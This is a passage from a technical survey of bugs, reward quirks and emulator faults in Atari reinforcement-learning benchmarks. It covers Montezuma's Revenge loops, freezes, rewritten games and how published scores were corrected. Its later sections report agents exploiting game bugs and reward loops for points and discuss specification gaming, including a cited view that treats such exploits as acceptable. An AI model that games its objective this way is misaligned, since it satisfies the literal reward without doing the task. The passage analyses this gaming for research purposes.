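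In the agent's sequence, the level ended with Q\*bert on the bottom row and Coily just above him. ChildOfCv guesses that the double move sent Coily to row 7 of a six-row pyramid. The game stores the horizontal positions of falling objects in a list with one entry for each row below the top. The list has no entry for a seventh row, and the next byte in memory holds the countdown for the end-of-level bonus. The game would therefore keep overwriting the countdown with Coily's position, so the countdown would never reach zero and the level would never end.

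The theory would also explain the stream of points if the game adds bonus points for as long as the countdown runs. A bonus that the game should award once, for completing the level, would then continue indefinitely. The theory fits the absence of enemies on the screen and FujiSkunk's memory that Coily had to be on the pyramid, but it does not explain why the split-second pause matters.

ChildOfCv called it "just a theory" and had not yet reproduced the bug on a system that displays the console's memory. ALE could be used for this because it can return the whole memory at every step. The console's memory starts at hexadecimal address 80 and the countdown is at D0, so the countdown is the 81st byte. A researcher could replay the agent's moves and check whether Coily's position overwrites that byte each time the countdown should be nearing zero.

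## Bugs in Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers have found bugs in Montezuma's Revenge, as in Q\*bert, that let an agent collect points indefinitely while staying on the same level. Another bug seems to stop an agent on its last life from reaching the next level. These bugs are separate from the score rollover at a million points. The game's rewards are so rare that researchers built special methods to explore it, and these methods exposed the bugs by reaching situations that ordinary RL agents never see.

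### Rooms, keys and levels

The player climbs ladders and ropes through the maze while avoiding skulls and other hazards. Opening a door uses up a key. Each level ends in a treasure room, where every gem is worth 1,000 points. The game moves the player to the next level after some time in this room. All levels after the third are nearly identical to it, so researchers consider the game solved when an agent finishes level 3, although play continues until the agent runs out of lives.

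The first reward is a key in the starting room. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting it by random play as a product:

p(first key) = p(down ladder 1) × p(down rope) × p(down ladder 2) × p(jump over skull) × p(up ladder 3)

If each of the five parts of the sequence had a one in ten chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed once in 100,000 attempts. Salimans and Chen report that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. At four frames per step, that is roughly nine hours of play.

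An agent that learns only from rewards has nothing to learn from until it finds one. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) reports that DQN and similar agents scored 2,500 points or less on Montezuma's Revenge, even with up to 22 billion frames of training, and did not finish the first level. Researchers then gave agents an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, an approach called intrinsic motivation. The best of these agents averaged about 11,500 points. The game became a standard test of exploration, a method's ability to find rewards that it can't reach by chance.

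### How Go-Explore searches the maze

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore's archive of saved states to avoid two weaknesses of intrinsic motivation. An agent may leave one part of the maze half explored, use up the extra reward elsewhere and never go back. The random actions it takes to explore also make it fail on the way to distant rooms.

The archive groups similar states into cells. In the version without knowledge of the game, a cell is a greyscale copy of the screen, shrunk to 11 × 8 pixels with only a few brightness levels. In the version with knowledge of the game, a cell consists of the level, the room, the player's position and the rooms where the player found the keys they now hold. For each cell, the archive stores an emulator state, the actions that led to that state and the score.

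Go-Explore picks a cell, favoring those it has visited less often, and restores its stored state. It then takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the player moves in a consistent direction. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, the new route replaces the old one.

Go-Explore's first phase produces a fixed list of actions, which fails as soon as sticky actions change the timing, so a second phase trains a neural network using the "backward algorithm" of Salimans and Chen. Training starts from a state just before the end of a recorded game. Once at least 20% of the attempts do as well as the recording from that point, the starting state moves a little further back, until the agent can play from the beginning. If a reward requires N correct actions in a row, the training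 time grows with about N² instead of exponentially. Salimans and Chen used one recording of their own play, made with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. Go-Explore makes its own recordings, and the researchers usually trained on ten at a time.

### Endless gems in the treasure room

A particular sequence of actions in the treasure room stops the game from moving the player to the next level. The player can then stay in the room indefinitely while new gems keep appearing. Thirty-five gems are worth slightly more than the 34,900 points that Ecoffet and colleagues report as the average human expert score.

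Go-Explore found the bug during its first phase. Hobbyists already knew about it. Ecoffet and colleagues took its name, the "treasure room curse", from the Atari Compendium's list of hidden features in Atari 2600 games. The bug's appearance on that list suggests the fault is in the game program, not in ALE.

Of 100 runs without knowledge of the game, 57 finished level 1, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used the bug. The rules of the archive help explain why the bug was so common. When Go-Explore collects an extra gem, it has a higher-scoring route to a cell already in the archive, so it replaces the old route and resets its count of how often it has chosen that cell. The reset makes it more likely to return to the cell and collect another gem. The version with knowledge of the game spent less time on the bug because it was more likely to choose cells on the highest level it had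 reached. None of its highest-scoring routes used the bug.

Before the second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues discarded every route that ended below the highest level reached in the archive. The bug traps the player in the treasure room, so a route that reached level 2 can't have triggered it on level 1. This rule could miss a route that triggered the bug in level 2's treasure room, but only one of the 100 runs finished level 2, so few routes can have got that far.

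The agents trained on the remaining recordings averaged 43,763 points. Ecoffet and colleagues say they obtained this result without knowledge of the game, but their filter needed the level number, which they count as knowledge of the game. The level number affected only the choice of recordings and was never given to the agents.

### The last-life bug

In their 2021 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues added a variant of Go-Explore in which a neural network plays its way back to the chosen cell, instead of restoring a saved state, and then explores from there. For this variant, and only in Montezuma's Revenge, they ended each episode at the first death "to deal with an ALE bug". The bug apparently prevents an agent on its last life from passing to the next level.

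The variant's training gives the agent little reason to avoid losing lives. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each intermediate goal on its route and 3 for reaching the last cell, plus the game's own rewards, clipped to between −2 and 2. Losing a life carries no direct penalty. It may even save time, because the game returns the player to where they entered the room, so an agent that has just picked up a key on the far side could get back to the entrance without walking.

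Go-Explore's archive doesn't discourage losing lives either. Its cells for the game include the room, level, position and keys, but not the number of lives left. A route that has used all but one life can therefore lead to the same cell as a route that has used none, and if their scores are equal, Go-Explore keeps the shorter one.

Only the variant needed the rule, probably because it returns to a cell by playing its way back. It can't undo a death, so it is more likely to reach the end of a level on its last life. When Go-Explore restores saved states instead, it can abandon a branch in which the player died and continue from a state saved before the death.

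The agents from Go-Explore's second phase also play through whole games, but they seldom die. In Ecoffet and colleagues' 2019 work, many were still alive at the time limit. Without the limit, the best one finished 1,441 levels in 28.7 hours before it ran out of lives. The last-life bug could have done such an agent very little harm.

The variant that plays its way back averaged 97,728 points. Ending episodes at the first death avoids the bug but also removes the points an agent could have earned with its remaining lives, so the score is more likely to understate than overstate the agents' ability.

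The 2019 version also ended its exploration episodes at the first death, for an unrelated reason. The software detected a change of room by a sudden jump in the player's position from one side of the screen to the other. A player who enters from the left and dies on the right makes the same jump, so the software could have recorded a move to another room. Ecoffet and colleagues could have handled this case separately but thought doing so would be unnecessarily complicated.

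### The middle-room bug

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, reported another bug that can give unlimited points. They found it with a tree search that branches out from saved states and keeps the most promising branches. Like Go-Explore, their method first searches for high-scoring routes and then uses the backward algorithm to train an agent on them.

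The search runs 128 copies of the game in four groups of 32. In each round, every copy plays for 5 to 15 steps, mostly repeating one random action. If a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with a clone of the highest-scoring survivor in its group. If several survivors are tied, the program chooses the one in the least familiar state. It estimates unfamiliarity from how badly a neural network predicts the output of another, fixed network for the same image. After 10 to 20 rounds, the group restarts from its best copy. A group that has fallen behind the highest score in any group then restarts from the leading copy.

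The bug occurs in each level's middle room, which contains a torch and a rolling skull. A player carrying a key hangs on the rope on the right, jumps left and hits the platform where the skull patrols. The key then disappears and the score goes up. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can fetch it and repeat the trick indefinitely.

This is especially harmful to a search that ranks copies by score. A copy that has just exchanged its key for points ranks above one that is still carrying its key to a door. Under the rules above, its whole group would soon restart from a state without the key, and the other groups could follow. Mhammedi and Cohan write that the loop traps the agent on the same level and prevents further exploration.

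They do not explain the cause. Opening a door also uses up a key, so the game may register contact with the platform as an opened door, but this is a guess. They also do not report testing the bug on a real console, which is how the emulator was ruled out as the cause of the Q\*bert bug.

### Detecting the jump from the screen

Mhammedi and Cohan kept the bug out of their search with a detector that examines the screen whenever a copy receives a positive reward. It works in three steps:

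1. **Identify the room.** The detector cuts a square of 20 × 20 pixels from a fixed part of the screen that looks different in the middle room from anywhere else. It compares this square with stored examples from the middle rooms of several levels. If the difference is below a small threshold, the player is in the middle room.
2. **Identify the jump.** The detector takes the last four frames and looks only at the area around the rope where the jump happens. It finds the largest change in any pixel from one frame to the next. A change above a second threshold indicates the sudden movement of a player jumping off the rope.
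3. **Discard the branch.** If both checks succeed, the program marks the copy as dead, just as if it had lost a life. The copy can no longer become the best in its group, and at the next replacement it becomes a clone of the best survivor.

The measure of difference in the first step is the Euclidean distance. If c(i) is the brightness of pixel i in the current square and k(i) its brightness in a stored example, then

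distance = √[(c(1) − k(1))² + (c(2) − k(2))² + … + (c(400) − k(400))²]

A distance of zero means that the two squares are identical. The detector needs several examples because the room's appearance can vary between levels.

Neither check would be enough alone, because the player can earn points in other rooms and movement near the rope is harmless if it earns nothing. Even combined with the reward, the two checks are only indirect evidence of the bug, because the detector never confirms that a key has disappeared. It could therefore discard a legitimate reward that coincided with movement near the rope.

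Mhammedi and Cohan report no error rates, but a missed case could do far more damage than a false alarm because it could spread to every group. A false alarm loses only one of 128 branches, which the search can easily replace.

The detector is also specific to this game. Mhammedi and Cohan present their results as obtained without domain-specific knowledge, but someone had to recognise the bug, collect images of the middle room and mark the area around the rope. This is much less help than a map of the maze, but the search relied on it to avoid the loop.

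### The key that reappears

The loop depends on the first room's key reappearing, which is easy to mistake for a separate bug. Salimans and Chen noticed the key's return when their trained agent scored 74,500 points, 3,000 more than the recording it had learned from. The agent mostly followed the recording and gained points by picking up more gems. But almost nine minutes into the game (4:25 in a double-speed video), a key had reappeared, and the agent used it to take a different route.

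Salimans and Chen call the key's unexpected reappearance "a feature of the game that was unknown to us" and do not attribute it to faulty emulation. Mhammedi and Cohan agree that it is a feature, because some levels require the first room's key more than once. Players could not finish those levels if the key didn't return, so the programmers very probably intended it.

Some of the best agents that Mhammedi and Cohan trained make heavy use of this feature. They move back and forth between the first room and a neighbouring one until the key reappears, so they don't have to fetch keys from distant rooms. This sometimes lets them finish a level faster, and Mhammedi and Cohan attribute the especially high scores of their best runs to it. The researchers don't report how the same agents would score without waiting for keys, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

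An agent that waits for a key and uses it to open a door is advancing within the game's rules. In the middle-room loop, the agent also gets the key legitimately, but the game then rewards it for touching a platform. Preventing the key from reappearing would stop the loop but would make some levels impossible to finish, so a correction has to target the false reward, as the detector does.

### Which scores include which corrections

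Mhammedi and Cohan ran their search 100 times with sticky actions, for 400 million frames each time. The routes it found averaged 98,249 points. They then did ten training runs, each on ten recordings and repeated with five random seeds, and tested the best version of each agent over 500 episodes. The ten runs had a mean score of 196,312 points, with individual run averages ranging from 130,501 to 263,111.

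The evaluation program checked for the treasure-room bug and discarded any episode with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points. An episode that happened to reach the time limit after 29 such rewards would have stayed in the average, with up to 29,000 points from the bug, or about 15% of the mean score.

The middle-room bug is a more serious source of uncertainty. The detector was active only during the search, and the agents then trained on the game's original rewards. Mhammedi and Cohan describe no check for this bug during training or evaluation. The recordings should contain no examples of it, so the agents are less likely to have learned it. But after an agent matched a section of a recording during training, it could play on for up to about 1,100 frames, and it could have found the bug then. Running the detector on the evaluation episodes would show whether any of the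 published points came from the middle room.

The main results on the game differ in how the researchers treated its bugs:

| Result | Score | Treatment of bugs and the returning key |
|---|---|---|
| Salimans and Chen, 2018 | 74,500 | Agent used the returning key |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, 2019, without game knowledge | 43,763 | Treasure-room recordings removed before training |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, 2019, with game knowledge | 666,474 | No filter needed, because the best routes did not use the treasure-room bug |
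| Ecoffet and colleagues, 2021, without game knowledge | 43,791 | Score too low for the million-point patch to matter |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, 2021, with game knowledge | 1,731,645 | Million-point patch |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, 2021, playing back to cells | 97,728 | Episodes ended at the first death |
| Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026 | 196,312 | Middle-room detector during the search, treasure-room episodes discarded in evaluation, returning key allowed |

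All the scores except the first, Salimans and Chen's 74,500, come from tests with sticky actions. Their agent's average fell to 10,000 under those conditions, so the 74,500 is not comparable with the other scores. The best agent from 2019 scored 18,003,200 points without a time limit, so Ecoffet and colleagues must have corrected for the rollover in that score too.

The closest comparison for the 2026 score of 196,312 points is the 43,791 that Go-Explore scored in 2021 without knowledge of the game. The newer score is about 4.5 times as high. The returning key doesn't make the comparison unfair, because Go-Explore's agents had access to it too. Points from the middle-room bug would make it unfair, but they would have to account for more than 150,000 of the total to erase the difference.

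## Faults in emulators and in rewritten games

The bugs in Q\*bert and Montezuma's Revenge let an agent collect points for as long as it keeps playing. BattleZone and Yar's Revenge can instead freeze, so that the game continues indefinitely but stops giving points. Toromanoff and colleagues found these freezes by chance after they removed the usual time limit on episodes. More than 20 hours of random actions produced neither a reward nor a game over. BattleZone froze consistently and Yar's Revenge less often, and the researchers suspected that other games could freeze too.

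They blame the emulator but do not report a test on a real console. The fault could also be in the cartridges' code, as it was in Q\*bert. They do not name the version of ALE or Stella when describing the freezes, so it is hard to tell whether a later release has fixed them.

### How a freeze spoils training

Toromanoff and colleagues write that a single freeze, if nothing interrupts it, is enough to hamper a whole training run. The main reason is the replay memory, the store of past steps that agents such as DQN and Rainbow learn from. It typically holds the latest million steps. At four frames per step, an agent takes 15 steps a second and replaces the memory's entire contents in about 18.5 hours of play. After 20 hours in a frozen game, the agent can learn only from steps that show the same situation with no reward.

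Rainbow replays badly predicted steps more often, which probably helps at first because a frozen game is easy to predict. But it can't replay useful steps that are no longer in its memory.

A freeze also uses up training time. Without a time limit, the frozen episode lasts for the rest of the run. Even with SABER's 100-hour cap, one freeze would take up almost 11% of a run of 200 million frames.

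The agent gets no special penalty that would teach it to avoid the freeze. If V is the value of the frozen state, meaning the discounted reward the agent can expect from it, then

V = 0 + γV

and since γ is less than 1, V must be 0. A game over has the same value. The agent therefore has as much reason to avoid a freeze as to avoid losing its last life, but no more.

Toromanoff and colleagues recommend ending an episode after 18,000 frames, or five minutes, without a reward. A freeze then adds only 4,500 steps to the memory, less than 0.5% of its capacity. The rule works without knowledge of the game or the cause of the freeze, and it doesn't interrupt an agent that keeps scoring for hours. The agent still loses any points it would have earned without the freeze, so its score may be too low.

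The rule has no effect on bugs that keep awarding points, because every reward restarts the five-minute timer. It can also cut off legitimate play in a game where rewards are very rare. A program that mistakenly counts 18,000 agent steps instead of frames would wait 20 minutes instead of five.

### Games that wait for a button

Some games, such as Breakout, wait for the player to press the fire button. Toromanoff and colleagues say that this wait is "definitely not a bug" and that a general agent should learn to press the button. The wait can still harm training by filling the replay memory with useless steps.

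According to the Farama Foundation, games that start when the player presses fire also start with fire combined with any joystick direction. Nine of the 18 actions include fire, so a random player needs two steps on average to start the game. The chance of not pressing fire for 20 hours is practically zero, so the freezes in BattleZone and Yar's Revenge must have another cause. However, the 18 actions do not include the console's switches, such as reset, so a person at the console might be able to restart the game.

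A trained agent usually takes the action it rates highest, so it can wait much longer than a random player. Suppose it wrongly rates "left" highest on Breakout's waiting screen and acts at random 1% of the time. With all 18 actions available, it would press fire after about 200 steps, or 13 seconds. With Breakout's reduced set of four actions, only one of which is fire, it would take about 400 steps. An agent that never acts at random could wait until the episode reaches its time limit.

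Toromanoff and colleagues think the full set of actions probably makes the button harder to learn, because the agent has more actions to try, though the calculation above suggests that the full set makes the button easier to find by chance. They also think the problem is worse when training episodes continue after a lost life, since many games then need another press.

The Farama Foundation suggests that the researcher's program press the button after every reset and, where necessary, after every lost life. This saves training time but gives the agent help that is specific to the game. A laboratory that does this sets an easier task than one that makes the agent learn to press the button itself.

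In Tennis, an agent may do better by not serving. Random play loses far more points than it wins, whereas an agent that never serves scores zero. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents do learn not to serve. The five-minute rule ends such an episode, but the score is still zero.

### The same game name with different settings

Two researchers who report scores in Breakout may have trained their agents on different tasks. They may have used different ROMs if they did the work before ALE began checking ROMs in version 0.7. Fixes to ALE's code can also change a task without changing its name, as happened when ALE corrected how episodes end in Q\*bert and Chopper Command. A new release of the Stella emulator could have a similar effect if it handles an instruction differently. The Farama Foundation's history of environment versions covers names and settings but not Stella releases, so researchers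 have to record the emulator version separately.

By default, most ALE environments offer only the actions that have an effect in the game. Toromanoff and colleagues report that, for some games, this reduced set differs between versions of the standard Atari library, and that the difference caused a failure to reproduce results in Breakout. They cite a 2018 blog post by Fabio Graetz but do not say which actions changed. They avoid the problem by always using all 18 actions.

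Castro found that using the reduced action set can change DQN's performance considerably. In Phoenix, for example, it leaves eight actions, because several joystick positions have the same effect. He also points out that people originally played Breakout and Pong with a paddle, a dial that moves smoothly. ALE replaces the dial with separate left and right actions, and changing this conversion could make Breakout easier or harder even with the same ROM.

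Names that differ only slightly can stand for quite different settings. The Farama Foundation's naming scheme gives these defaults:

| Name | Frames per action | Chance of repeating the previous action |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout-v0 | 2 to 4, at random | 25% |
| Breakout-v4 | 2 to 4, at random | 0% |
| BreakoutDeterministic-v4 | 4 | 0% |
| BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0% |
| ALE/Breakout-v5 | 4 | 25% |

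In version 0.11, the Farama Foundation cut the number of registered names from 960 to 210 and kept only the last two patterns in the table. Researchers can still recreate the older environments by entering the settings themselves.

The number of frames per action can affect scores through the time limit. A limit of 27,000 agent steps allows 30 minutes of play at four frames per action but 7.5 minutes at one. An agent that scores at a steady rate would get four times as many points at four frames per action. Researchers often add their own frame skipping to the "NoFrameskip" version, so readers can't tell from the name how many frames each action lasted. Castro notes that the early ALE papers used five frames per action and that DQN changed this to four.

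Many games also have built-in modes and difficulty levels. Breakout has 12 modes and two difficulty levels, so ALE offers 24 variants of it. Most researchers use the default, but a paper could report a score from another variant under the game's name alone.

### Original game code on a graphics processor

Some researchers have replaced ALE's emulator to make training faster. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through GPU Atari Emulation* (Dalton, Frosio and Garland, 2019) presented CuLE, which runs thousands of games at once on a graphics processor (GPU). It produced 41,000 to 155,000 frames a second on one GPU, depending on the game.

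CuLE runs the original ROMs, so bugs in the game programs should still be there. Its developers call it a port of ALE but do not describe the code that turns scores into rewards. If they copied the reward code from ALE, CuLE would have the same rollover fault.

CuLE and ALE start episodes differently. ALE runs 64 start-up frames, and the researcher's software then runs a random number of extra frames, up to 30. This would slow down a GPU running thousands of games in step, so CuLE prepares 30 random starting states in advance and copies one of them whenever a game ends.

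CuLE also separates the game code from the graphics. One program on the GPU runs the game code and saves the instructions for the console's graphics chip. A second program carries out those instructions later, and CuLE can skip it for frames the agent won't see. On the real console, the graphics chip also detects when objects overlap, and games can use this to decide whether a shot has hit. Dalton and colleagues do not explain how the game code gets this information in time. If the information is wrong or late, the score could change even though CuLE runs the original ROM.

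CuLE's developers compared it with OpenAI Gym, which runs ALE. They trained an agent on CuLE, tested the agent on both systems during training, and found no relevant statistical difference in the average scores. Each test used ten copies of the game on each system, or 250 for Ms. Pac-Man, where scores vary more.

The test is good evidence that ordinary play earns similar rewards on both systems, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers got the CuLE scores by running its code on a CPU, not a GPU. The agents were also fairly weak. In the paper's speed comparisons, the target score in Asterix was 1,000 points, far too low to reveal a rollover at a million.

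Repeating the check would now be difficult. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) reported in *JAXtari* that they could not get CuLE to work on modern hardware. CuLE depends on software from around 2019, and they got errors both when following the installation instructions and when using the supplied containers.

### Games rewritten for fast training

For JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues rewrote 45 Atari games in JAX, a Python library for fast calculation on GPUs, without using the ROMs. In their 15-game benchmark, JAXtari reaches at least a million steps a second, compared with a maximum of 360,000 for ALE's fastest version. They also rewrote each game's scoring rules, so rewards come from those rules and not from a counter in the console's memory.

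The researchers check each game in four stages:

1. A language model compiles a list of the game's rules, including its scoring, from the Farama Foundation's documentation and the original manuals.
2. A second language model compares the list with the new code. It looks for rules that the code lacks and for code that no rule explains.
3. People review the results and play the new game side by side with the original in ALE.
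4. The researchers train the same agent on both versions and compare how its scores develop.

In Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. Pressing fire reverses the floe's direction and normally removes one block from the igloo. The second stage showed that, in the new code, pressing fire removed no blocks once the igloo was complete, a rule that was not in the list. Human testers confirmed that the original game behaves the same way. The check can therefore preserve details that the manuals omit, but only if a programmer has already put them into the code.

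The language model is much less likely to notice a missing bug. Manuals don't describe bugs, so the list of rules wouldn't include the endless gems in Montezuma's Revenge. If the new code also lacks the bug, the model will find no difference between the code and the list. A human tester would have to trigger the bug in the original game by chance. Training an agent is unlikely to help, because ordinary agents would rarely, if ever, reach the treasure room.

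Rewritten games may also handle score rollovers differently. The published Frostbite checklist covers the points for ice blocks, fish and completed igloos, but not the size of the score counter. In sample code for Kangaroo, JAXtari stores points as 32-bit integers, which can go up to about 2.1 billion. If it stores total scores that way too, an agent that passed a million would keep its points in JAXtari but could lose them in ALE.

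For the comparison with ALE, Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, on 15 games, with three runs per game and ten million steps per run. The scores developed similarly, and the final values were "in the same order of magnitude". This supports their claim that the two versions are similarly hard to learn. But an order-of-magnitude match is not precise enough for comparing published scores, because 2,000 and 8,000 points would also match.

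The researchers acknowledge that timing, collisions and rare situations in JAXtari may differ from the original games. JAXtari also generates random events differently and calculates positions with decimal fractions. The researchers warn against using it in studies that need exact emulation. Anyone reporting a score from JAXtari's Breakout should therefore name JAXtari as well as the game.

*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) describes Jaxtari, another system that is easy to confuse with this one. Jaxtari also uses JAX but runs the original ROMs. A published table shows how well it conforms on each game, with a short fingerprint of each ROM.

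### Simplified games in MinAtar

Young and Tian (2019) introduced MinAtar for experiments that need less computation. It contains small versions of Asterix, Breakout, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders, each on a 10 × 10 grid, and is not meant to reproduce Atari scores. The agent gets 1 point for each success, such as breaking a brick or picking up treasure. The only exception is a bonus of up to 10 points in Seaquest for surfacing with six divers, depending on how much oxygen is left.

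Researchers don't need to clip rewards this small, so the agent learns from the same numbers that they report. A score that counts successes one at a time is also very unlikely to reach its counter's limit.

MinAtar's games differ from the originals in many ways. The player has one life and six actions, and can't move and fire at the same time. Space Invaders has no defensive bunkers and no mystery ship crossing the top of the screen, and Breakout has three rows of bricks. Because of these deliberate design changes, there is no reason to expect a bug in an Atari cartridge to appear in MinAtar.

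Young and Tian trained agents on all five games to show that the games still pose interesting problems. They do not present this as a check of the rewards against ALE, and comparing scores directly would make little sense because the point values differ. Later work has tested whether MinAtar and ALE lead to similar conclusions about training methods. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) used MinAtar to measure the effects of several extensions to DQN, and *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) describes it as a good testbed for reproducing ALE studies of which parts of an agent matter.

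Simplified games can also go on too long. *Grid-to-Graph* (2021) set a limit of 5,000 steps because some agents were good enough to play certain MinAtar games indefinitely. This limit serves a different purpose from Toromanoff and colleagues' rule for frozen games.

### Rewards read by a camera

In *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), a robot moves a real joystick and watches the game through a camera. The game runs in ALE on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, rather than on a real console, so any fault in ALE's rewards would remain.

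The computer shows each reward beside the game as a pair of square black-and-white markers. The first marker stands for 0, 1 or −1, so the agent can't see how many points it earned. The second cycles through three patterns, changing after each nonzero reward, so the agent can tell two rewards in quick succession from a single one.

The camera takes 30 pictures a second while the game shows 60 frames, so at most two rewards can arrive between pictures, and the second marker can represent both. If the camera missed a picture, three rewards could return the marker to its starting pattern and go unnoticed. Javed and colleagues do not explain how long the first marker shows each value. If it shows each value for only one frame, the camera could miss whether the reward was positive or negative.

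They publish no error rate for the rewards and no comparison between the camera's readings and ALE's own. They measured a delay of about 165 milliseconds, or ten game frames, for the whole system. Their agents learned in all six games they tried, over about 145 hours of experiments, so the readings must have been accurate enough for learning. The settings also include a limit of 18,000 frames without a reward, the same number Toromanoff and colleagues recommend.

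An earlier version of the project apparently used a real console. *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), the Canadian research institute Amii's summary of a talk by the programmer John Carmack, describes a robot that used a camera and a mechanical joystick to play on one. The summary doesn't explain how the robot obtained its rewards or whether anyone checked them against ALE.

One possibility is to read the score from the screen. Misreading a single frame would then produce two false rewards that cancel out in the total, just as a single misreading of the counter does in ALE. Rollovers would also remain, because the displayed score would still return to zero.

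As with the Q\*bert bug, using a real console to replay the moves that lead to the BattleZone freeze could show whether the emulator causes it.

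## Telling a bug from legitimate play

Researchers can replay a fault on a real console to check whether the emulator causes it, but this test doesn't settle whether points earned from a quirk in the game should count. The Q\*bert agent that collected almost a million points on a blinking pyramid did what its training had rewarded. Whether its score should count depends on what researchers want the benchmark to measure.

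### Two views of the score

On one view, the task is to maximise the score the program computes. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses Atari to explain this view. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. When researchers use Atari games to compare learning algorithms, they want to know whether the algorithms can solve difficult tasks. The paper therefore calls whether an agent used a loophole "unimportant in this context", and even treats an exploit as a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to reach its objective.

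Good arguments support this view. Every method plays the same game and could find the same flaw. Finding it may also be hard, since only one of the six training runs in the Q\*bert experiment did. The rule leaves no room for judgement, so researchers can't dismiss a rival's high score as a trick while keeping their own. ALE is also a test for methods that work without knowledge of particular games, but someone who removes exploits by hand has to know each game well, as Mhammedi and Cohan did when they built their detector for the middle-room bug in Montezuma's Revenge.

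The opposing view is that the benchmark exists to measure playing ability, so points from a malfunction don't count. The benchmark's original aim supports this view. *The Arcade Learning Environment* gives that aim as "general competency across the gamut of Atari 2600 games". The benchmark's developers proposed that researchers tune a method on a few games and then test it on games it has never seen. A bug in one game doesn't help in any other, so points from it reveal little about general competency. They also distort the human-normalised score, because the human player's points came from normal play.

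Krakovna and colleagues see exploits as a problem wherever people care about the outcome itself. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such results to the specification, not the learning algorithm. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from the flipped block to Move 37, which surprised experts and helped the Go program AlphaGo win a game. They write that there is no objective way to tell the good solutions from the bad.

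Both views are reasonable, depending on the claim. A researcher can count every point when claiming only that one algorithm finds more reward than another, but has to leave out points from a level that failed to end when claiming that an agent plays Q\*bert better than people do.

### Loops within the rules

Many high-scoring tricks involve no obvious malfunction. In the other Q\*bert trick that Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe, the agent gathers some points, stops trying to complete the level, and waits for an enemy to come next to it. It then jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life, but the points for the enemy are enough to earn a new one, so it can repeat the cycle.

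The agent could learn this only because its training episodes continued after a lost life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose that setting to allow strategies that span several lives. If each death had ended the episode, the agent would probably never have received the points that make the jump worthwhile.

If a loop takes t seconds, earns g points and costs no lives overall, then after T seconds it has earned

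score from the loop = g × T / t

A loop worth 500 points every ten seconds would earn 90,000 points in 30 minutes and 18 million in 100 hours. The loop has no natural end, so the total depends on the time limit.

Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014), in *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, had already found three such loops, in Gopher, Elevator Action and Krull. They evolved neural networks on 61 games, with 15,000 episodes per game, and selected the networks by final game score. In those three games, the score stayed finite only because they stopped every episode after 50,000 frames, or about 14 minutes.

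The three loops have little else in common. In Gopher, the agent protects its last carrot from the gopher with fast, well-aimed shovel blows. The player is supposed to do this, and the agent just keeps it up for longer than a person could.

The Krull loop depends on how the game awards extra lives. According to the researchers' University of Texas at Austin video page, *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, the agent survives a stage called the Widow of the Web and receives an extra life. It loses that life crossing the Iron Desert, and the game returns it to the web. Hausknecht and colleagues think this is more likely to be a design flaw, because most Atari games award extra lives at score thresholds that grow exponentially.

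Extra-life thresholds that grow further apart stop this kind of loop. Suppose a game gives extra lives at 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 points, and each round of the loop earns 10,000 points and uses up one life. The first two rounds each earn back the life they use. The next extra life takes two more rounds, and the one after that takes four, so the agent soon runs out of lives, whereas in Krull every round earns a new one.

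In Elevator Action, the agent repeats a series of timed jumps and ducks to avoid bullets and defeat enemies. According to the video page, bullets sometimes touch the player, who starts the death animation but doesn't die. The researchers ask, "Perhaps this was a bug in the game?" but report no test that would answer the question. Some of the points may therefore come from good timing and others from a bug.

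### Loops that keep scores low

Toromanoff and colleagues found a less successful kind of loop in Bank Heist. A bonus reappears whenever the player changes level, and their agent learned to collect it repeatedly until time ran out, never reaching a good score. They saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham but describe it in detail only for Kangaroo, where the agent collects easy rewards on the first level and never tries to reach the second. Elevator Action and Krull also appear in the 2014 work, but the loops may be different, since the earlier agents scored well.

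Discounting helps to explain why an agent would settle for a poor loop. Suppose that a loop gives a clipped reward of 1 every 50 steps, and that normal play gives ten such rewards close together at the end of every 300 steps. Normal play earns 10 in the time the loop earns 6. But with γ = 0.99, their discounted values at the start are

loop: 0.99^50 / (1 − 0.99^50) ≈ 1.53

normal play: 10 × 0.99^300 / (1 − 0.99^300) ≈ 0.52

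The agent therefore values the loop about three times as highly. These numbers are only an illustration. Toromanoff and colleagues attribute the loops to agents settling early on a poor strategy, and they did not measure the effect of discounting.

The Bank Heist score needs no correction, because the agent neither played well nor scored well and so failed on either view. The two views conflict only when a trick earns more than normal play would.

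### Bowling and the clipped strike

Bowling works correctly, but reward clipping changes which strategy is best for the agent. Toromanoff and colleagues report that their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares. A perfect series of strikes leads to one large reward of 300 points, which clipping cuts to 1. Knocking down a single pin also gives a reward of 1, so the agent gets more reward from many small scores.

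Under the usual rules of bowling, a game has ten frames with up to two balls in each, and a strike ends the frame after one ball. An agent that knocks down at least one pin with every ball but always leaves one standing can collect up to 20 clipped rewards. Its real score can't exceed 90, because it knocks down at most nine pins per frame and earns no bonuses.

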